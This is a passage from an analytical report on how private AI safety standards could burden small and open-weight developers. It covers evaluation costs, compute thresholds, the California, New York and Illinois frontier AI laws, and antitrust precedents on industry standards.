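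Tests for dangerous abilities are more expensive because someone has to build them first. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone tried it on a model. If each developer had to commission its own test, small developers would pay as much as Google. A standards body could instead buy the flaws once and let every developer use the test.

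Specialists' time adds to the bill. In a hypothetical but modest example, ten experts working for four weeks at $200 an hour would cost $320,000. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that a full programme to evaluate the new abilities of reasoning models thoroughly and on time may cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year". A commentator quoted on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Apollo Research* page guessed loosely, for the sake of argument, that a large lab would need $25 million a year to reproduce the work of two outside testing groups, METR and Apollo Research. That would be a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run, but a quarter of the revenue of a company with $100 million in annual sales.

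These figures run from thousands of dollars to tens of millions, so the burden on a small firm depends mainly on which tests a standard requires. A firm that reaches an ability a year after the leaders can often use existing tests. Each run also costs less because, according to the talk, an ability becomes much cheaper to run soon after it first appears.

Repeated testing can multiply the cost. Axios reported in July that Anthropic had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI had endorsed a version without that requirement. A company with one model would pay for tests twice a year even if it had changed nothing. Retesting a closed model makes sense because its developer keeps adjusting it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that audit conclusions can become misleading within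 days or weeks. A published weights file never changes, so retesting is useful mainly if testers have better methods or want to examine versions that other people have modified.

Even developers that can afford an evaluation may not get one in time if there are too few qualified testers. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, often through a single shared connection with a cap on use. If a standard accepted only certified evaluators and the large labs booked most of their time, a start-up able to pay the fee might still miss its release date. An earlier draft of California's law postponed audits until 2030 to let the new industry of AI auditors grow, according to a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis.

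Open weights make part of an evaluation easier, because an evaluator with the file can run the model as often as its computing budget allows without asking the developer for more access. But an audit designed for closed labs may suit an open-weight developer badly. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for closed-weight models and state that only part of their proposal is relevant to open ones. A standards body that adopted it unchanged would require open-weight developers to prove things about a service they may not run. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers, and want the few leading companies to reach the second soon. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so no developer could meet a standard that required them today, including the labs that wrote it.

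### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold limits safety duties to developers whose training runs exceed a certain number of arithmetic operations. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 33 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. One that uses 40 billion at a time and learns from 15 trillion tokens needs 3.6 × 10^24, less than 4% of the threshold.

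Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Few small companies can spend that on one model, so a rule with that threshold applies to few of them at first. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the same run costs $48 million after three years and $23 million after five. A fixed threshold will therefore apply to more small firms over time, even if they are only repeating what the leaders did years earlier.

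New York's first version would have avoided this. It covered a model only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. In the example, a run of 10^26 operations would no longer be covered after a year, when its cost fell to $97 million. Legislators later removed the dollar test to match California, which relies on an annual review. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions to keep up with the frontier.

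Distillation creates the opposite problem, because it can produce a small model that performs nearly as well as a large one with far less compute. The first version of New York's law also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, a threshold mentioned in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final law omits that clause, which would have covered much smaller companies. A standards body could base its threshold on a model's abilities instead of its compute. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Nobel and colleagues write that open models often trail closed ones by less than six months, so this definition would cover the leading open-weight developers however little they spent.

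It can be unclear who counts as the developer of a fine-tuned model. A start-up might take another company's model, trained with 10^26 operations, and fine-tune it with 10^22 more, which costs about $14,000 at the prices above. California, New York and Illinois all count fine-tuning toward a model's total compute. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute, so the start-up appears to be exempt. The Illinois wording is less explicit but probably leads to the same result. A private standard that attributed all of a model's training compute to whoever modified it last would impose a frontier lab's duties on the start-up because it spent $14,000 on fine-tuning.

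### How three states divide the duties

All three laws have two tiers. A company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
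| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for large developers | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
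| Annual independent audit | None | None | Large developers, from 2028 |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places light duties on smaller frontier developers. They must publish a short report when they release a model, with details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

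Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's printed text (2026), large developers share the cost of running the programme, and only they face fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

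Illinois followed on July 6 with what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state audit mandate. A company that first becomes a large developer after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty begins. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor with experience in engaging experts on frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These conditions protect the audit's independence but reduce the number of firms that can do it. A $5 million audit would cost a company just over the revenue threshold slightly less than 1% of its revenue.

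The revenue test has some odd results. A 20-person lab is large if a big technology company owns it, while a start-up that has raised $2 billion and sold very little is not. Still, the test protects small firms better than the compute threshold does, because cheaper computing does not push a company over the revenue limit.

None of the three laws prohibits open weights. They define deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model, so publishing weights is legal but triggers a report. A company has to describe how it secures its weights only if they are "unreleased." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together have become a national standard in practice, and an open-weight developer can comply with it.

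A private standard could still gain some force through these laws. Each requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If the leading labs wrote a standard and it became the consensus, other large developers, but not smaller ones, would have to explain publicly how they deal with it.

### Access controls

Access controls limit who may use a model. A standard might require developers to check their customers' identities, release a new model to a few chosen organizations first, or allow only approved companies to host it.

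Identity checks cost a closed service a small amount per customer. At $2 a check, a start-up with 10,000 customers pays $20,000 and a lab with 100 million pays $200 million, so small firms bear no special burden apart from losing customers who dislike handing over documents. An open-weight developer can ask for identification before a download, but anyone who passes the check can send the file to someone who would have failed it.

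An open-weight developer can also release a model in stages, for example by first sharing the weights with ten hospitals under contract or running the model as a closed service for a few months. The state laws do not count sharing a model mainly for evaluation as deployment. Once the developer publishes the weights, however, it can no longer choose who has them, so a standard that keeps a model at the restricted stage indefinitely bans the open version. A standard that delays publication by three months raises the developer's costs but still allows open release.

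Delay is hardest on a company with only one product. A start-up that spends $2 million a month needs another $6 million to survive three months without income from its new model. Google can cover its spending during the same delay with income from its other businesses.

Hosting limits are more restrictive than an added cost but less restrictive than a ban. If the main cloud companies accepted only certified models, people could still download an uncertified one and run it on their own machines. But large models need several expensive chips, which most small customers rent. The model's developer would keep the users who have their own chips and lose many of the others. Whether the cloud companies' refusal would be lawful is a separate question.

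Developers can test models and stage their release without keeping the weights closed. A Manhattan Institute proposal would protect labs from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, provided that each lab releases open-weight versions of its models at regular intervals, after outside evaluators have checked the risks. A developer whose model passes the evaluation could still offer it with open weights.

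### Economic models of openness rules

Economists have begun to model rules about openness, but they have mostly studied rules that encourage it. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe a developer of a general model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer chooses a level of openness between 0, where it releases nothing, and 1, where everything is public and free of restrictions. A regulator sets a threshold θ, and a developer that stays below it pays a penalty p. The developer keeps its model closed if

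p < θ × [(δ − ε − c) × α₁ + α₀]

α₀ is the model's performance before the specialist improves it, and α₁ is its performance afterwards, which also equals the revenue the two firms share. Under a closed model, the developer receives a share δ of that revenue. Per unit of performance, the developer gains ε in reputation from openness, and hosting costs c. The bracket is the revenue the developer gives up by opening the model plus the cost of preparing the release, minus its reputation gain and hosting savings.

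With α₀ = 1, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15, c = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.2, the penalty has to reach about 0.27, roughly a quarter of the shared revenue, before the developer opens its model. A smaller penalty takes money from the developer without making the model more open. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer leaves the market. Well-chosen rules can make both firms better off when the original model is weak, but they mostly shift money from the developer to the specialist when it is strong.

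A closed-weights standard would do the reverse and penalise openness. Qiu and colleagues do not analyse that case, but their equations give an idea of the cost to the specialist. At openness ω, it improves the model by

ω × [1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω] / 2

With the same numbers, the improvement is 0.495 at full openness and 0.06 at an openness of 0.2. If the firms kept dividing revenue as before, a rule capping openness at 0.2 would cut the specialist's contribution by almost nine-tenths. The model leaves out competing developers and any harm from misuse, so it can't show whether the rule would be worth that loss.

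Xu and colleagues' economic model includes a competitor that arrives later. An established developer sets its fee and its openness, and a company that builds applications adapts the developer's AI model for its users. Openness makes the AI model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes switching to the newcomer easier. Meanwhile, the application company gains experience that is useful only with the first developer's AI model.

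When this experience matters little, the established developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. When it matters more, the developer still charges a high fee but restricts openness to keep the customer. When it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee and opens its model somewhat, because a customer with enough experience will stay anyway.

A law that required full openness could therefore backfire. The developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would stop offering the low fee, and the application company might adapt the model less. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the early loss exceeds the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if what the company has learned also applies to the newcomer's model.

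Their result is evidence against compulsory openness, but it does not support compulsory closure. If anything, the first case suggests that a closed-weights rule would do the most damage where customers can switch easily, because developers there would choose full openness without the rule. Their definition of openness also includes documentation and tools, which a closed-weights rule would not affect.

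*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a minimum safety level for two companies that develop an AI product one after the other. A weak minimum can make the product less safe than having no rule, while some stronger rules leave both companies better off because each can rely on the other to do its part. Regulating only one company cannot achieve all of these gains. A standard that puts every duty on the original developer, or every duty on the start-ups that adapt its model, may therefore be worse for both than one that divides the duties between them.

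### When a rule helps a small firm

A safety requirement can also help a small company sell its product. A hospital may trust Google because it knows the name, but it has to investigate a start-up. If 50 customers would each spend $40,000 checking the start-up's model, one $500,000 audit that they all accept saves $1.5 million. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help in this way and to let careful developers show that they are better than careless ones. The start-up benefits only if it can find an auditor it can afford and its customers believe the result.

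The same audit does less for an open-weight developer that earns nothing from its model, because the savings would go mostly to its users and to the companies that host it. A closed-weights rule gives that developer no such option, however much it would pay. The most exposed small firms are therefore those that publish powerful models and those that depend on them. A small closed developer is at more risk from expensive tests required regardless of revenue, or from a long wait for an evaluator.

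## When a standard harms competition and not only a competitor

A developer that loses its business because of a safety standard may have no antitrust claim. Before a court considers whether the standard makes anyone safer, the developer has to show that the standard actually closes the market to its product and that buyers are worse off because they pay more, get a worse product, buy less or lose a choice they valued.

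Whether a standard closes a market depends mostly on what buyers can still do with a product that has no certificate.

### Gas burners, oil rods and pipe couplings

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke* (1961), the maker of a ceramic gas burner for heating houses sued the American Gas Association and ten of its members: two gas utilities, two pipeline companies and six burner makers. The association tested burners and put a seal on those that passed. The complaint alleged that the tests were not objective, that competitors influenced them, and that the association had twice failed to approve Radiant's burner even though it was safer and more efficient than approved ones. It also alleged that the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal.

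The lower courts dismissed the case. The appeals court reasoned that the public had lost nothing, because the complaint did not show that burner sales had fallen appreciably or that buyers had lost a superior product. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Nobody would buy even a good burner without gas to burn in it, and the Court treated a joint refusal to supply that gas as unlawful by its nature, even if the victim is "so small that his destruction makes little difference to the economy". The Court decided only that the company could continue its lawsuit. It did not decide whether the refusal had happened.

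The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result in *Consolidated Metal Products, Inc. v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988). Consolidated had found a cheaper way to make sucker rods, which connect a pump deep in an oil well to the machinery at the surface, using three pieces instead of one. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, took almost two years to let the company put the API monogram on its rods. Everyone agreed that the monogram helped sales. But Consolidated had sold nearly 12 million feet of rods without it in 1981, and buyers could use them like any others.

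The court ruled for the API even though the delay may have been unjustified. It reasoned that an association that only gives its opinion of a product does not exclude the product, because buyers may ignore the opinion. The court also thought that if the API misjudged rods, some buyers would try uncertified ones, find that they worked, and stop relying on the monogram. Meanwhile, a manufacturer could offer warranties, free samples or third-party tests.

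That argument applies only partly to AI. A company can easily try an uncertified open-weight model and quickly find out whether it sorts invoices correctly. But the company can't learn from this trial whether a stranger will use another copy to attack a hospital's network. A certificate that is wrong about this danger could keep influencing buyers for a long time, because they would have no experience to check it against.

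In *Clamp-All Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), the First Circuit considered what a joint standard does for buyers. An association of pipe makers wrote a specification for the coupling its members sold and persuaded private standards bodies and plumbing code authorities to refer to it. Clamp-All made a wider, more durable coupling with a list price four to five times as high. It argued that the specification and the efforts to get others to adopt it unreasonably restrained trade.

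Judge Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, disagreed. The specification gave builders and plumbers a cheap way to check what they were buying, and writing it once cost less than having every manufacturer write its own. If Clamp-All lost sales because its competitors had made information cheaper, its loss came from the kind of improvement that antitrust law is meant to encourage. Breyer said a standard could still be unlawful if it had no legitimate purpose or was "unnecessarily harmful". His examples were a firm that coerces a standards body or conspires with it to get its own specification adopted, and a firm that stops competitors from seeking approval. Clamp-All had not shown any such conduct.

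The association didn't have to write a specification for Clamp-All's product, just as General Motors doesn't have to certify Toyotas. By the same reasoning, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish a specification for running closed models safely, and an open-weight developer could not complain about being left out. This defence would be weaker if they offered to certify frontier models in general but wrote requirements that only closed models could meet. Breyer noted that the association's specification clearly covered one type of coupling and that nobody had shown it misled buyers.

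*Radiant Burners* is still good law for a standard that denies buyers something they need. But Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, writes that the Supreme Court in the 1960s applied something close to a per se rule to private safety standards, and that courts now judge such standards under the rule of reason unless they are a cover for a cartel.

### The security software case

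The closest software case concerned the testing of computer security products. NSS Labs tested these products and sold reports comparing them. In September 2018 it sued three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), in which vendors could outvote testing companies.

AMTSO had adopted a standard that required testers to show vendors their test plans in advance. NSS Labs said this let vendors prepare their products for the test, which gave customers a false picture of how well the products protected them. It also alleged that the vendors had agreed not to deal with testers that ignored the standard. According to the complaint, a Symantec representative had told AMTSO's members by email that his company would refuse to deal with such testers.

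In August 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation* but allowed NSS Labs to amend it. The standard was voluntary, and NSS Labs was still testing products without following it. The complaint defined four markets but did not identify substitutes for the products in them. The judge could not tell whether Symantec and ESET made up 1% or 100% of the vendors that might hire NSS Labs. NSS Labs linked its lost revenue to the boycott but did not explain how the boycott harmed competition. ESET also had a simpler defence, that it had voted against the standard.

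NSS Labs filed a new complaint in October, and the defendants again asked the judge to dismiss it. Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, reports that NSS Labs dropped the case the day before its response was due. In a statement on 3 December, NSS Labs (2019) said it did so because AMTSO had become fairer and vendors were working better with testers. CrowdStrike was already out of the case. TechTarget reports that in a separate settlement over unfavourable test results, NSS Labs withdrew the results and apologised. In April 2020 the judge refused AMTSO's request for attorney fees, according to Law360.

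The case ended without a ruling on the amended complaint, and NSS Labs kept the right to sue again. The 2019 order is mainly useful as a guide to what a complaint should include. An AI developer would need to name the hosts or customers that turned it away, say how much of the market they control, and explain what happened to prices or quality afterwards.

A 2004 federal law protects standards development organisations from the per se rule, and AMTSO claimed that protection. The U.S. Department of Justice filed a statement urging the judge not to dismiss the per se claims on this ground, because whether AMTSO qualified depended on disputed facts. The judge agreed that the facts might be in dispute and decided the motion on other grounds. Whether an organisation qualifies for the protection could become an issue again with the planned AI standards body.

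### Who could make an AI standard binding

Since the planned standards body could not force anyone to comply, its standard would bind outsiders only through the companies they depend on.

Cloud hosts come closest to the gas utilities in *Radiant Burners*. Google is planning the standards body and also sells cloud computing, so it resembles both a burner maker and a gas utility. Developers could use other clouds if Google alone refused to host uncertified models, but if the large cloud companies agreed with the labs to refuse, many customers would have nowhere practical to run one. A cloud company that studied the standard and independently decided to follow it would be more like an oil company that trusted the API monogram.

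Some buyers can run an open-weight model without a cloud provider. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta's Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studio desktops. That may be enough for a law office. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, and even if each pair of desktops handled 500 tokens a second, it would need more than 1,000 pairs. A refusal by the cloud companies to host open-weight models could therefore shut those models out of the market for large customers but not small ones.

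Model repositories are websites where people download weights. If a repository removed uncertified models, they would be harder to find, but their developers could host the files themselves. At half a byte per parameter, Meta's model is a file of about 400 gigabytes. At five cents per gigabyte, each download would cost $20 to send, and 100,000 downloads would cost $2 million. Peer-to-peer sharing, in which users send pieces of the file to one another, would cut this to almost nothing. Removal is therefore usually a nuisance for a well-known developer, though it could be worse for a little-known one.

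Companies that buy AI could also insist on certified models. If each company decides this independently, the case looks like *Consolidated*, no matter how many do it. The case is different if the labs use their contracts to force the choice. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to sell only to companies that used no uncertified models. A bank that needed one of the three labs' models for its hardest work would then have to give up open-weight models for everything else.

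The labs already put other kinds of restrictions in their contracts. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing products. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025 and xAI's the following January. US law generally lets a company choose its customers when it acts alone, so these decisions would be hard to challenge in court. An agreement among three labs to apply the same restriction would be much easier to challenge.

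A standard can also harm competition through insurers, though less obviously. Hovenkamp notes that insurers often belong to standards bodies and sometimes refuse to insure products that do not meet the standard. If an insurer instead charged a hospital $100,000 more for using an uncertified model that saved it $500,000, the hospital would keep the model. If every insurer refused coverage, the hospital would have little choice but to drop the model, because few hospitals can operate uninsured. But a court would probably respect a refusal that an insurer based on its own estimate of the risk, because the insurer has its own money at stake.

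Governments can enforce a standard more thoroughly than any of these companies can. Clamp-All had about 65% of the coupling market in Massachusetts, where for several years only its product met the state's requirements. Firms that persuade a government to adopt a standard are generally immune from antitrust liability for the harm the adoption causes.

### Are open and closed models in the same market?

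A plaintiff that has shown closure must still show harm in a market, and courts define a market by what buyers would accept as a substitute. According to FindLaw's summary of *United States v. du Pont* (1956), du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane was less than 20% of all flexible packaging, and buyers could use other materials. The Supreme Court treated all flexible packaging as the market and ruled for du Pont.

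Economists often test whether products are substitutes by imagining a small price rise. Suppose a single company controlled every closed model, charged 70 cents per million tokens, and spent 30 cents to serve them, earning 40 cents. Raising the price by 5%, to 73.5 cents, would increase its earnings per million tokens to 43.5 cents, but the increase would be profitable only if the company kept at least 92% of its sales. If more than 8% moved to open-weight models, open and closed models would belong in the same market.

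The test can mislead when prices are already too high. A monopolist raises its price until some buyers switch to inferior products, so their switching at today's price does not prove that the seller lacks market power. Economists have criticised the du Pont decision on this ground for decades.

Nobody appears to have published the data needed to run the test properly for AI, but large buyers treat the two kinds of model as substitutes for some work. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting, reports that AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models and aims for 70% within a year. AT&T's chief data and AI officer said the company moves a task when an open model is cheaper and about as accurate. The dating company Tinder began moving some user requests to open models after its projected annual AI bill rose from $1 million in January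 to $10 million in July.

These companies still use the closed labs' models, but they send routine requests to cheap models and keep the expensive ones for difficult work. That makes it unrealistic to put every AI model in one market, or to put all the open models in a separate one. A market for routine business tasks would include both open and closed models, and a separate market for the hardest tasks might include only the best closed models.

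A third group of buyers cannot send their data to an outside company, so a closed model that runs only on its developer's computers is no substitute for an open-weight one, which may be their only option. Courts allow a plaintiff to define a smaller market like this within a larger one. The harm in that market would be easy to see, because a closed-weights rule would eventually leave these buyers with only old models. But if the labs sell little or nothing to them, the plaintiff would find it harder to explain what the labs gained.

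### How far behind open models are

The boundary between routine and difficult work moves with the gap in ability between open and closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the four highest-scoring models in an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps its own index, put the average gap at about four months.

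Mozilla also estimated the gap between open and closed models from the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The gap was about 4.4 months, so the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. When a closed model succeeded half the time on 12-hour tasks, an open model would have done so on tasks of about seven hours, and a buyer could use either for shorter tasks.

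These figures date from September, and Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every round of releases. In October, Patience reported that Meta had released Muse Wonder, its first closed model at the frontier. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model.

Open models are only a few months behind closed ones, which suggests that they compete for most ordinary work now and will soon compete for much of the work that is difficult today. The small gap also means that a standard requiring closed weights could harm this competition quickly. Existing copies of open models would keep working, but a year later they would be about 16 months behind the frontier instead of four, if closed models kept improving at the same pace.

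### Market shares

Estimates of market shares come mostly from investors and sellers. Brookings relies on figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, and those figures put Anthropic first. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, puts OpenAI first. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates this year's business spending on AI at $177 billion. The Chinese news site 观察者网 relays the report's details in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). They come mainly from a September survey of 400 decision-makers at US companies. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the data company Databricks has instead measured what its own customers use.

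| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings, from Menlo | Business market for AI models, end of 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% |
| a16z | Surveyed companies' spending on models | OpenAI about 56% |
| 观察者网, from Menlo | All business spending on AI, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together 69% |
| 观察者网, from Menlo | Use of models, September 2026 | Open models 19% |
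| Blake, from Databricks | Tokens processed for Databricks customers, November 2026 | Open models 30.9% |

The 88% and 69% figures for the three labs' combined share have different denominators, so the share did not fall from one to the other. The 69% is a share of all company spending on AI, and that share was 50% a year earlier. Brookings applies the 2025 shares to a $37 billion market, but Menlo Ventures (2025) gives $37 billion as total spending on generative AI, about half of which went to applications.

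Menlo's 19% for open models appears to be a share of tokens. Over the year, use of open models grew 22.5-fold and use of closed models 12.1-fold, which would raise open models' share of tokens from 11% to about 19%. If the 19% is a share of tokens, open models received only about 4% of the revenue. They processed about 2.9 quadrillion tokens a month at an average price of 13 cents per million, or roughly $380 million a month. Closed models would have processed the other 81% of tokens at 70 cents per million, bringing in about $8.7 billion a month.

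A defendant could cite the 4% to argue that open models are too small to matter, or the 31% at Databricks to argue that the labs face strong competition and have little power over price. Patience offers the plaintiff an answer to the first argument. Open-weight models can limit what closed labs charge without winning much of the market, because customers can threaten to switch. Revenue share is a particularly poor measure of a competitor whose main effect is to lower prices.

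Because the labs would be acting together, their combined market power matters, even if none of them could raise its price alone. Hovenkamp writes that a standards body covering a whole industry typically has enough market power for an antitrust case. Three labs that receive most of what businesses spend on models would find it hard to deny that they have that much power together.

Shares also go out of date quickly. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports that in mid-2025 closed models handled 87% of business use, and only 11% of companies had changed their model provider in the previous year. In Databricks data covering more than 10,000 organisations, the open share rose from 7.3% to 30.9% between July and November 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that these organisations increasingly use several suppliers.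 But they are all Databricks customers, so the open share may have risen faster among them than in the market as a whole.

If all the open-model use in Menlo's figures moved to closed models at the average closed price, buyers would pay 57 cents more per million tokens, or almost $20 billion a year in total. Excluding open models would cost buyers less than that, because some would keep using the open models they already have, others would choose the cheapest closed models or use AI less, and the labs might still undercut one another. Even a tenth of that amount would be substantial harm to buyers, but a plaintiff would have to support its estimate with evidence about actual customers.

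### When ten developers leave and prices stay the same

Suppose a standard requires a certificate that costs $1 million, and ten small developers stop releasing models because they cannot afford it. Together, their models accounted for 1% of business use. The developers' customers switch to other models, pay the same price and notice no difference in quality.

The ten developers could cite *Radiant Burners*, in which the Supreme Court held that a victim's small size does not excuse a boycott. But the Court was applying what amounted to a per se rule. In *NSS Labs* the judge found that a plausible justification in the standard itself was enough to rule out per se treatment, and an AI safety standard would almost certainly contain one. Under the rule of reason, the ten would have to show harm to buyers, which is close to what the appeals court had required in *Radiant Burners* before the Supreme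 Court reversed it. They would probably lose on these facts, even if the certificate were useless.

The developers' best reply is that a standard can harm buyers without raising prices. The current price should be compared with what buyers would have paid without the standard, and AI prices have been falling fast. The average price of open models fell 3.3-fold in a year, to 13 cents per million tokens. If the standard kept it at 13 cents when it would otherwise have fallen as much again, buyers would be paying 9 cents too much, even though the price hadn't risen. Ten developers with 1% of the market would have trouble proving that their competition would have lowered prices that much, since the larger open-weight developers would presumably have kept cutting prices without them. They would have a better case if one of them was about to release a much cheaper model.

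An average can also hide the loss of a product that a few people need. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. If a standard drove out the only developer serving a similar group in the United States, the general price of AI would not change, but those users would have no substitute. The developer could then try to define a market around them, though it would need evidence that other models could not serve them, because courts are suspicious of markets that contain only the plaintiff's product.

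Losing one large developer could harm competition far more than losing all ten small ones. Kimi models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, account for 61% of US companies' spending on open models, and Chinese models together account for 89%. A standard that led American cloud companies to drop Kimi could raise prices for routine work even if every small developer survived. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta also publish weights, so a plaintiff would have to show that their models could not replace Kimi, or that the standard shut them out too.

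## How courts judge whether a standard has a technical basis

An excluded developer that proves harm to buyers must still answer the sponsors' claim that their standard prevents something dangerous. Judges seldom decide for themselves whether such a claim is true. They look mainly at who set the standard and how, and plaintiffs have done much better by proving that a competitor manipulated a standard than by proving that it was wrong.

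### Plastic conduit and a packed meeting

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), began with a dispute over electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building's walls. Almost all conduit was steel until Indian Head began selling a plastic version in 1980. Indian Head said its conduit bent more easily, cost less to install and was less prone to short circuits. But there were also scientific grounds for concern that the plastic, polyvinyl chloride, might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes.

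The National Fire Protection Association, a private group with more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code. Twenty-five states had adopted the Code word for word, and 19 others had adopted it with only minor changes. Many insurers, inspectors and contractors would not accept products that fell outside the Code. Indian Head asked the association to approve plastic conduit in the 1981 edition, and one of its professional panels agreed. The proposal then needed only a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting.

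Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, planned with other steel companies to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. None of the recruits spoke, and few had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted as instructed, the other members present favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

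Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued under Section 1. Allied admitted conspiring with the rest of the steel group to keep plastic out of the Code and having a financial interest in doing so.

The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly on a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had subverted the association's process, harmed competition, and opposed plastic conduit in a more restrictive way than necessary. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million, for profits lost because the Code left out its product. The award did not cover losses from governments adopting the Code.

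The trial judge set the verdict aside under the immunity for lobbying, because Allied had genuinely hoped to influence the states and cities that copy the Code into law. An appeals court reversed that ruling, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by seven votes to two. No government had given the association any authority, and some of its voting members stood to gain by restricting competition. A company that helps decide a standard under those conditions has no immunity for the harm the standard does in the market independently of its adoption into law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be in a similar position if their representatives voted on the rules of the planned AI standards body.

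The Court also said that a private safety standard is likely to help competition when it rests on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and procedures prevent members with a financial interest from biasing the result. The Court said this only to explain why most lower courts apply the rule of reason to product standards. It expressly declined to set out rules for liability, and it did not review whether Allied's conduct had violated the Sherman Act.

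The Court listed jury findings, none of which settled whether plastic conduit was safe. The association approved it for buildings under three storeys in the 1984 Code and for all buildings in 1987.

Hovenkamp says the steel makers told their voters to reject plastic "without regard to merit", but omits the jury's finding that Allied partly believed plastic was dangerous. That finding makes the case more relevant to AI, because an executive at a closed lab may sincerely fear open weights and also expect to profit from restricting them. Allied was still liable because the jury also found that it had subverted the process.

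### A letter about a boiler device

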